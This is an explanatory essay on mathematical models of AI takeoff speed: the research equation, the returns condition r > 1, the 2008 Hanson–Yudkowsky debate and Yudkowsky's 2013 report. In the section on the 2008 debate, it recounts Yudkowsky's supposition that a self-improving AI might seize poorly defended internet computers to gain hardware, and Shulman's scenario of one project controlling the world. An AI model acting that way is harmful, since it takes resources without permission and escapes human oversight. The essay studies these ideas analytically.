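# How parameterized takeoff models changed the debate over AI takeoff

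## Takeoff speed and the equation that later models share

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from matching people at some cognitive work to far exceeding them. People who expect a takeoff disagree about whether it would last weeks, years or decades. The length matters because governments, companies and safety researchers can react to a slow takeoff as it happens but may be unable to react to a fast one. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, mostly in words. Since 2023, researchers have restated much of the argument in mathematical models with named parameters, such as how quickly new improvements to AI software become harder to find. Many of these models share an equation from the economics of growth. The contents of that equation do much to determine whether the models settled the older disagreements, moved them into the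 choice of numbers or left some of them out.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea of a machine-driven explosion is older than the 2008 debate. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers usually quote a second version, from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

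Everything up to the better machines follows from the definition. The explosion does not. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the line designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet the whole series levels off about 21% above the first machine. To get an explosion one needs a premise about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement buys. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite Good's sentence as a case of treating full automation of AI research as enough for an explosion. They object that none need follow if ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input runs short. (Good's other conclusion, that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, needs less help, since an ultraintelligent machine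 is far ahead by definition.)

### Three shapes of growth

Let A be the level of a technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and let its growth rate be the percentage by which it rises in a year. If the growth rate falls as A rises, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though A may still grow without limit. If the growth rate stays constant, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If the growth rate rises, doublings get shorter, and if each is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

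*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, recounts a toy model of that last case, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI does the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the AI researchers and so halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the total never passes four years no matter how many doublings follow. Computer speed therefore reaches infinity at the four-year mark, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone who works with such models expects a real quantity to reach infinity, so something outside the model must start to limit growth before then.

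The shape of the curve also depends on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

### The research equation

The equation that decides between these shapes in most later models is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

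The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how researchers produce economic growth. The left side is the speed at which A improves, and R is the amount of research effort at that moment. (Some versions multiply the right side by a constant, which sets the units.) The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses:

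growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Both exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in one input when the other inputs stay the same. The first exponent, λ, measures how strongly the rate of progress responds to more research being done at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.52 if λ = 0.6, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

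The second exponent, β, measures how fast improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can sustain falls to 71% of its previous value. At β = 0, improvements don't get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers sustains exponential growth indefinitely. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is this case with λ = 1.

Jones had reason to doubt Romer's assumption, which implies that growth should speed up as the number of researchers rises. The density of transistors on computer chips grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Jones converts this into a β of about 0.2. For the productivity of the whole US economy, with λ set to 1, β is about 3.

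When β is above zero, A can grow exponentially only if R does, and in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of R. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) write this ratio as r and follow earlier economists in calling it the returns to research effort. It is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In an economy where the researchers are human, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and so ultimately on the birth rate.

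### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips does not change. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in step with A. Writing C for the fixed computing power, R = C · A. Substituting this into the research equation gives

growth rate of A = C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r > 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows. At r = 1.2, one doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which supply 1.2 doublings of research effort for the next round. At r = 0.8, one doubling of effort supplies only 0.8 doublings for the next round. The condition r > 1 is therefore the condition for a software intelligence explosion, which is self-sustaining acceleration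 from better algorithms alone.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. When A doubles, the doubled research effort multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, and the greater difficulty of new ideas multiplies it by 0.71. The product is 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into a finite time, about 15 times the length of the first. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 107% as long as the one before. The table compares these two cases with an exponential and with a second way of getting r = 1.2, measuring time in units of the first doubling.

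| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Finite limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 13.9 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 10 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 | about 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 97% | 8.6 | about 29 |

Takeoff can be slow even when r is above 1. In the third row, software has to improve a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles, and until then the "explosive" case is less than twice as fast as the case that fizzles. The last row has the same r as the third, but its limit is twice as far away, because r determines only whether growth accelerates, while the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. Neither r nor this gap determines how long the first doubling takes. If it takes a year, the limit in the third row is 15 years away. If there are enough AI researchers at the start to shorten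 it to a month, software improves a thousandfold in 14 months even with r = 0.8. In any of these cases, efficiency may also reach a ceiling long before the interesting part of the curve.

The threshold of 1 is also specific to this set-up. In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues analyze a model in which better technology raises economic output, output is invested in more capital, and capital does the research. Growth in that model becomes infinite in finite time if r plus capital's exponent in production exceeds 1. If that exponent is one third, r only has to exceed two thirds. Holding the number of chips fixed is therefore a conservative assumption over any period long enough to build more of them.

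*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by contrast, objects that a differential equation lets every improvement feed back at once, whereas AI developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. If that loop has a minimum duration, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so growth can't reach a singularity at a finite date, however large the gain per round. Growth can still be faster than exponential. The paper expects exponential progress at human speed to accelerate for a period, settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and eventually plateau. That seems more realistic, and it barely weakens r > 1 as a test for acceleration, but it makes the computed date of a singularity nearly meaningless as a forecast.

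### Effective compute and substitution

A developer can train a more capable AI by using more chips or by finding algorithms that need fewer. Effective compute, a term that recurs in the models, accounts for both. It is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it (software efficiency). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, a developer who kept the same chips would have had 700 times the effective compute in 2026. The factor varies with the task and the size of the model, so a single number for software efficiency is always an average.

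The derivation of r > 1 requires A to measure how many AI researchers a chip can run, but the 700-fold figure is for training. More efficient training yields better models, and whether better models speed up research as much as more models would is a separate empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by splitting the loop into two elasticities, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research progress, and multiplying them. The simple derivation uses λ in place of that product.

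The derivation also treats research effort as a single input, when AI research needs both workers and computing power to run their experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two have equal weight, and the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold while experiment compute stays fixed. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, research effort rises about fiftyfold. At σ = 1 it rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5 it not quite doubles, and adding more researchers would never take it past double. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total research effort. Research effort then stops rising in step with A, and growth slows again, however favourable λ and β looked at the start.

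The history of research gives some grounds for taking low values of σ seriously. Jones considers a case with σ = 1 where machines take over a growing share of research tasks. Growth explodes once that share reaches β, so if β is two thirds, automating two thirds of the tasks is enough. But scientists have been automating parts of their work for a century, with computers, lasers and DNA sequencers, and US growth has not accelerated. Jones grants that growth might have slowed without those tools. A σ below 1 would still help explain the lack of acceleration, because the tasks that machines cannot do would limit progress.

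### Turning a disagreement into a parameter

Two people can accept the research equation and agree that AI will do all the research, but still expect opposite outcomes because one puts r at 1.2 and the other at 0.8. In these debates r has become a crux, meaning that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion. Researchers can estimate r from historical data, most crudely by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research going into it. If software efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is about 2.

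Estimates of r can refer to different kinds of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the equation to technology across the whole economy, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.3. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, applies it to AI software, with a default r of 1.25. The two values are compatible, since ideas may well get harder to find at different speeds in different fields, but anyone who uses the wrong one will get the wrong shape of growth.

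The equation itself is also open to doubt. Erdil and colleagues tested it on US productivity data and could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the amount of research they measured had no effect on productivity. In computer chess, where the data are better, they found a statistically significant effect of research effort. But they could not correct for the effect of progress on effort, and they call the evidence weak.

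## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about intelligence explosions, which they called "foom", on the blog Overcoming Bias, where both were contributors. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their posts together with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Much of the book concerns how to reason about a machine that nobody has built yet, and its few equations are easy to miss.

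Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Although Hanson was the sceptic, he also expected that after the next big change in growth the economy would double every week to month, a rate most economists would call explosive. Growing at 3 or 4% a year, the world economy takes about two decades to double. Hanson thought they disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

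### Tools that improve tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving each other. It plans to put them through many rounds of improvement in private, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools often improve each other as an ordinary part of economic growth, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

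The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse most of them had seen. Engelbart had foreseen the technology unusually well, and he had a skilled team working on exactly the UberTool plan. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

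Yudkowsky thought the comparison was bizarre. He thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a mouse does little to speed up the engineers who invent the next device, whereas an AI that improved its own algorithms would be improving the inventor. Both explanations fit the facts about Engelbart, and one failed project isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

Hanson then turned to how far a leading project could pull ahead of its rivals. He argued that the lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small when information leaks, competitors share standards or they need each other's products. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form of life, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality between the first adopters and the rest. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.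 Yudkowsky accepted these factors but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

### Past jumps in growth as a guide

Hanson estimated the size of the next change from long-run history, which he described as a series of steady growth rates with rare jumps to faster ones. The jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He inferred from this pattern that another jump was perhaps already due, and that it would take a few years at most and lead to a new doubling time of between a week and a month. Four cases are not many, and Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

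Yudkowsky objected that a trend can't be trusted once its causes change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depends on human engineers who think at human speed. He saw no reason for the doubling to stay on its old schedule if the engineers thought a million times faster. He also complained that Hanson's method gave the same answer whatever the next innovation was. Yudkowsky could believe that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points would lead the economy to double every seven years, but not every month.

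Hanson thought the most likely route to machine intelligence was brain emulation, scanning a human brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer. He guessed that this would take two to six decades. In his scenario, dozens of groups attempt this when a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. The first working emulation is probably too expensive to be useful, but news of it attracts enormous investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways of emulating a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Developers quickly cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, but after that, further savings are hard to find. The winner might make trillions of dollars, and the whole economy would move to a faster growth rate, but nobody would take over the world.

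### The protected level

Yudkowsky's case starts from optimization, by which he meant any process that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones, such as natural selection or human thought. He separated the designs, which he called the object level, from the process that produces them, the meta level. In both examples, the meta level is "protected" from its own products. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not change how it works, and people still think with the same brain parts as the first farmers even though they have produced science.

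The products of a design process have occasionally changed the process itself. Natural selection produced sexual reproduction, which changed how selection works by letting it recombine genes. Writing and science improved how people think, though they had only a shallow effect on the brain. Yudkowsky held that such changes began new epochs in which everything went faster. An AI that fully understood its own source code could rewrite the whole process that designs it, leaving no part protected from change.

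Hanson tested the idea that changes to the meta level drive growth. If it were true, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the beginnings of natural selection and of human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He found that the historical record fits this prediction poorly. Humans, farming and industry changed growth rates by similar amounts, although only the first should have produced a huge change. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry without much effect. Hanson also warned that an AI might be able to change its own meta level but lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

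Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to predict growth rates. A wolf that uses 10% more energy to hunt 20% better is a better design, yet the same land will support fewer such wolves, so population is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. He split the speed of improvement into three parts: the resources available for the search, how efficiently the process uses them, and the number of good designs close to the existing ones. That is a reasonable answer to Hanson's test, but nobody had measured any of the three parts, and a theory with three free quantities can fit almost any history. Hanson replied that if the theory couldn't be connected to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data for it. Yudkowsky said that he only needed enough precision to answer the crude question of whether the curves fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth takeoff.

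### Cascades and insight

Yudkowsky also had reasons to expect sudden jumps even without an AI rewriting itself. One was the "cascade", in which each improvement makes the next one easier. The human line separated from the chimpanzee line only a few million years ago, and natural selection worked at a fairly constant rate on both, but a cascade of brain improvements began only in the human line. Farming may have started another cascade, since it led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing.

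Another was insight, by which Yudkowsky meant a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Engelbart's thousands of missing details matter less if one idea can replace a large share of them.

Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. Useful genes can't cross between species, so chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had. People can copy each other's ideas through imitation and conversation, which has limited how far any human group could get ahead. Hanson asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a human can't install an improved cortical algorithm. This explains why humans would fall behind, but not why other AI projects would, and Hanson said he was still waiting for the argument on that point.

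### Stall or explode

Yudkowsky's favourite analogy for self-improvement was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 out of layers of graphite and uranium. Whether its chain reaction grew or died away depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Yudkowsky recounts that Enrico Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. With the 57th in place and the control rods far enough out, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky proposed asking, similarly, how many further improvements each improvement to an AI sets off. He acknowledged that the analogy is inexact, because a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

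On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or explode when turned on itself. He considered progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely. A smooth takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

Yudkowsky's evidence against strongly diminishing returns was again the evolution of the brain, where natural selection did not seem to need exponentially more time for each additional step towards human intelligence. This is weak support, because it concerns a blind search through genes, and because nobody has a scale on which the steps are equal. A commenter, Phil Goetz, took the opposite view, arguing that research within one field brings only logarithmic returns and that Moore's law had lasted only because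 investment in chip-making kept growing exponentially. In the research equation, β describes this pattern. Yudkowsky thought that history had nearly ruled out a law of diminishing returns strong enough to matter, and he asked for some other obstacle that an AI would not simply remove.

A day later he added ways a slow AI might suddenly speed up. An AI on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its planned changes. If it then rented far more computers, or took over poorly defended ones on the internet, each later improvement would apply to all the new hardware. The brains of human ancestors grew fivefold in about five million years, whereas a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving designs, that would still be a large speed-up. He expected the real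 explosion when the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. With so many possible jumps and bottlenecks, he did not believe any mathematics could predict the path quantitatively.

### The equations of 2008

Two contributors wrote equations anyway, and one of them was Yudkowsky. The other was Shulman, who used Hanson's own scenario of brain emulation. In Shulman's guest post, s is the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years spent on improving emulations. The amount of computing hardware is h, which stays fixed in the short run, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Once the emulations do the research themselves,

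ds/dt = h · e(s)

Because efficiency e rises with s, growth leads to further growth. Shulman observed that steady doubling requires e to depend on s in one specific way, and that self-improvement slows drastically if e responds much less than that.

If e is proportional to s^r, the equation becomes the research equation with fixed chips and λ = 1, where r is the returns to software research. The condition for a software intelligence explosion, r > 1, was therefore available in November 2008, but nobody in the debate gave a value for r.

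Shulman also claimed that a large enough stock of hardware would turn slow improvement into an explosion. The equation doesn't support this, because h multiplies the whole right-hand side. Ten times the hardware takes the project along the same curve ten times as fast, and a curve that was flattening out would continue to do so. The extra speed might still be decisive against rivals. Hanson disputed even that, arguing that a project that keeps an emulated researcher in-house gives up the money it could earn by renting the researcher out. The ability to make emulations is then a source of wealth like any other, and anyone with wealth can pay for research. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money. Shulman answered that only the leader would know how to make cost-effective emulations and would get far more research for each dollar until others learned the method,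 so this part of the dispute depended on how long a project could keep its method secret.

In early December, Yudkowsky (2008) published *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the debate's fullest piece of mathematics, in which he tried to say exactly what he meant by recursion. He describes a friend who earns $100,000 a year, spends all of it, and is then persuaded to buy a single bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If the friend reinvested the payments, and the payments on those investments, the money would grow exponentially. Yudkowsky counts only reinvestment as strong recursion. His test for it is to add money to the system and see whether the rate of earning rises permanently.

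He then applied the idea to chips. Suppose that human engineers make computers faster along the curve e^t. Now let the engineers themselves be software that runs on the chips they design, and assume that progress depends on how long they have spent thinking, not on the calendar. If y is the time they have experienced, their chips run at speed e^y. That speed is also the rate at which they experience time, so

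dy/dt = e^y

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating from y = 0 at t = 0 gives 1 − e^(−y) = t, and so

y = −ln(1 − t)

As t approaches 1, y goes to infinity. One unit of t is the time human engineers would take to make chips e (about 2.7) times as fast, which is 26 months if speed doubles every 18 months. An endless amount of engineering would fit into that time. If the engineers move to new chips only after each full doubling, the total is 36 months, by the same arithmetic as in Solomonoff's 1985 model.

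Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast, and he considered faster minds less interesting than smarter ones. But he used the model to show the effect of a bottleneck. Suppose chip-making would have stagnated from 2020 to 2030 under human engineers. Engineers running as software would also have to work through ten years of stagnation, measured in their own experienced time. If they started at human speed in 2008 and their chips doubled in speed every 18 months of experienced time, those ten years would take about two weeks on the calendar.

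Yudkowsky also guessed in the post that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, Moore's law would slow from a doubling every 18 months to one every 19, and that computers from ten years in the future would only shorten the doubling time to 17 months. A commenter who had worked at Intel disagreed, saying that simulation limits how fast engineers can design a chip and that computers from ten years ahead might make the design cycle hundreds of times faster. The commenter assumed no gain in developing the manufacturing process, because much of that work consists of physical experiments. The two guesses about design are very far apart, and one could in principle measure the effect.

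### What the rule implies

Hanson had two objections to the chip model. First, several things that help each other grow need not produce accelerating growth, so calling a process recursive doesn't show that it will explode. Second, the model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest standard growth models contain. Hanson did not list them there, but a comparison with the research equation suggests that they include a variable number of researchers, duplicated work and a separate stock of capital.

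Yudkowsky replied that the rule does not always produce an explosion. The rule replaces a curve y = F(t), which describes progress without recursion, with dy/dt = F(y). If the returns are less than proportional, he said, the recursive process will be slower than the original. The table below shows the rule applied to five curves, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point.

| Progress without recursion | Progress with recursion | Percentage growth rate with recursion |
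|---|---|---|
| log t | roughly t · log t | falls |
| √t | t²/4 | falls |
| t | e^t | constant |
| t² | 1/(C − t) | rises, infinite at t = C |
| e^t | −ln(C − t) | rises, infinite at t = C |

Weak returns prevent an explosion, but Yudkowsky was wrong that they make the recursive process slower. In the second row, t²/4 overtakes √t at about t = 2.5 and stays ahead. Under his rule, progress speeds up whenever the level rises, so it stalls only if the level stops rising.

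The first two rows contradict "stall or explode" because they do neither, and any curve that bends less than a straight line gives a similar result. Exact exponential growth does need returns of exactly the right strength, as Yudkowsky said, but growth can look much like it for a long while without them. In the earlier examples with the research equation, a thousandfold gain took less than twice as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.2, so the range of returns that gives roughly exponential growth is fairly wide.

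Yudkowsky gave a better version of the argument when a commenter pressed him. He said that people notice and react to things over weeks, months and years, which is a small part of the range of speeds at which a machine could improve. Most possible AIs would therefore improve either much too slowly to matter or much too fast for people to follow. This version doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. The commenter answered that AI would begin at human speed, because people would do the work on it for years and it would depend on the human economy for parts. That seems right about the early stages, which largely determine how much warning anyone gets.

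### What they left unresolved

By 20 November Yudkowsky thought that he and Hanson were sorting things into different categories before either had made an argument. He wrote that anyone who uses the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI alike has nearly finished Hanson's thesis already. Hanson said that people can only understand new things using concepts from old ones, and that he preferred the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky's concepts were mostly his own, but he did not think this was a reason to prefer the economists' concepts for an event unlike anything they had studied.

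They also disagreed about how exact a forecast should be. For something truly new, Yudkowsky trusted only causal reasoning, and only where it strongly favoured a loose conclusion such as "things should speed up here". Hanson wanted an analysis detailed enough to criticise, like those economists publish. On 21 November he suggested a pause until Yudkowsky was ready to make the key argument directly. Yudkowsky preferred to settle the premises one at a time.

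Economic theory that could have helped the debate already existed. Yudkowsky had written that economists mostly treat discoveries as coming from outside their models. Readers pointed him to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that models research itself and includes the work of Romer and Jones, and he added a correction to his post.

Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument after 2008 without settling it. LessWrong's page on the debate lists a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. In between, Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the dynamics of takeoff, which the 2013 book includes.

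The posts contain at least five disagreements, and a reader can side with Hanson on some and with Yudkowsky on others. Shulman, for instance, started from Hanson's scenario of brain emulations and reached an outcome in which one project controls the world.

1. How large are the returns to self-improvement? Yudkowsky thought that each improvement to an AI could set off more than one further improvement of similar size. Hanson expected people to find the easy gains first and the rest to be very hard.

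2. Does progress come from a few large insights or from many small ones? Hanson thought that key insights help but that most gains come from thousands of details. Yudkowsky thought that one abstract idea could open up a whole class of problems at once.

3. Does the takeoff happen in one project or across the whole economy? Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could outrun everyone else. Hanson expected leaks, trade and borrowed money to keep rivals close behind the leader.

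4. Does hardware or do ideas set the pace? Hanson's route depended on computers cheap enough to run a brain, and Shulman treated hardware as the limiting resource once emulations exist. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to do most of the work, and he called Moore's law a red herring.

5. Which past cases count as evidence? Hanson used farming, industry and Engelbart's laboratory. Yudkowsky used the first replicating molecules, the split between humans and chimpanzees, and Fermi's reactor.

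## First attempts to write the disagreement as growth curves, 2010–2018

In 2010 Anders Sandberg surveyed mathematical models of technological speed-up and found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Economists had equations for faster growth, and Hanson had written some for an economy of brain emulations, but none of them included a machine that designs a smarter machine. Over the next eight years several people tried to fill this gap, mostly by working out which shapes growth could take. Nobody estimated the returns that determine which shape it takes.

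### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) was the longest attempt, a 93-page report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Yudkowsky announced it as a compact successor to the 2008 debate and hoped that economists would take it up. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking an AI gains for the thinking it puts into getting more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms.

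Yudkowsky again used the reactor's multiplication factor k to sort the possible outcomes into a "fizzle" (k below 1), "combustion" (k slightly above 1) and an explosion (k well above 1). The argument for a fizzle is that most search problems need exponentially more computing power for each linear gain in performance. An AI that puts w units of work into itself then gains log w, and reinvesting that gain brings it to log(w + log w). For w = 1,000, that is a rise from 6.908 to 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. In combustion, AI joins an economy that already grows exponentially and gradually speeds it up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.

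The reactor also shows why k alone doesn't determine the speed. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the decay of fission products. The "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases at once, gave a k of only 0.9946 by themselves. The reaction couldn't keep going without the late neutrons, so it took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, building a chip factory is slow reinvestment, while rewriting code or renting servers is quick. Yudkowsky's fast takeoff therefore depends on the claims that returns are large and that an AI can get most of them without waiting for new factories.

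### Curves that history could rule out

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curves, say which past observations rule out the alternatives, and state what it assumes about how regular such curves are. Someone would then put the different positions into a common model, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which facts count against them. The last and most ambitious step was to assign prior probabilities to a wide range of curves, favouring simple ones, and update them on the historical record. Because the data were too thin to justify a single best-fitting curve, Yudkowsky wanted to discard the combinations that history contradicts and average over the rest.

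Hanson preferred to rely on measured trends. Yudkowsky objected with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky expected Moore's law to shift in a similar way, as he had in 2008, so he wanted to model the engineers and the difficulty of their work. He also complained that people who extrapolate trends all choose different ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law, Hanson extended his series of economic transitions, and an online commenter extrapolated from past beliefs in a coming new world, none of which has come true.

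In principle, the 2013 proposal meets Hanson's demand for tested concepts, because it rules out any curve that can't reproduce the past. It is unclear how many curves that test would exclude.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference in intelligence came from better algorithms. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor a smaller brain. Hominid brains grew, so he inferred that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

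He also argued from the mathematics of selection that the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped if each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before. A mutation with a fitness advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 768 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes nearly 7,700 generations.

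This is a better argument than the 2008 one about the time between fossils, but it concerns returns in surviving offspring rather than in the ability to design minds, which is what matters for an AI. Yudkowsky saw some of the gaps. Sexual selection may have rewarded small differences in intelligence far beyond their usefulness, and much of human success may come from language, a one-time gain that lets knowledge accumulate. He replied to the point about language that such a young species is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already.

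Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only a linear gain in search depth and Elo rating, which looks like diminishing returns. Better algorithms did far more. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. That gap gives Deep Rybka 3 odds of about 18 to 1 with a fifth of the computing power. But a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning, so the returns to hardware also look exponential when measured that way. Either side of the takeoff debate can therefore cite chess until someone establishes whether ratings or odds are the right measure.

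Yudkowsky claimed that Moore's law rules out any regular curve of rising difficulty that would prevent an explosion, because such a curve would also imply that human engineers couldn't have improved chips exponentially. This is wrong in general, since chips can improve exponentially even when r is well below 1 if the number of engineers also grows exponentially. But Yudkowsky also noted that computing power doubled in less time than Intel's investment in producing it, which suggests that r was above 1 for chips. He included this only as one item in a long list, and by then he expected algorithms to matter much more than chips.

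Yudkowsky used a 1999 online chess game as an example of how little a group gains from extra people. Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 in 62 moves, although the team voted on its moves with help from several strong young players. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which largely spoils the example. He thought that science also gains little from extra people, and he mostly blamed bureaucracy and the way human researchers work together. Slow progress despite ever more scientists could mean that ideas are getting harder to find (a high β) or that scientists duplicate and obstruct each other's work (a low λ). The difference matters because AI researchers that can copy skills and thoughts directly might escape the low λ but not the high β.

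He also observed that most laboratories close at night, and inferred that their equipment is available for more hours than their researchers are. But particle accelerators and large telescopes run on full schedules, so faster physicists and astronomers would mainly spend longer waiting to use them.

Yudkowsky moved towards Hanson's view on one point because chess programs had improved faster once their developers began sharing code. He now thought it at least conceivable that many AIs would trade improvements and stay level with each other. He still expected one to pull ahead, because with large enough returns even a short lead becomes decisive.

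### Why the report ended without an estimate

The report ends with an open problem. Yudkowsky judged the full programme would take at least a PhD thesis and perhaps a funded team. MIRI set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers and said it might pay for good work. Yudkowsky did not carry out even the first step, which was to turn one person's position into explicit curves.

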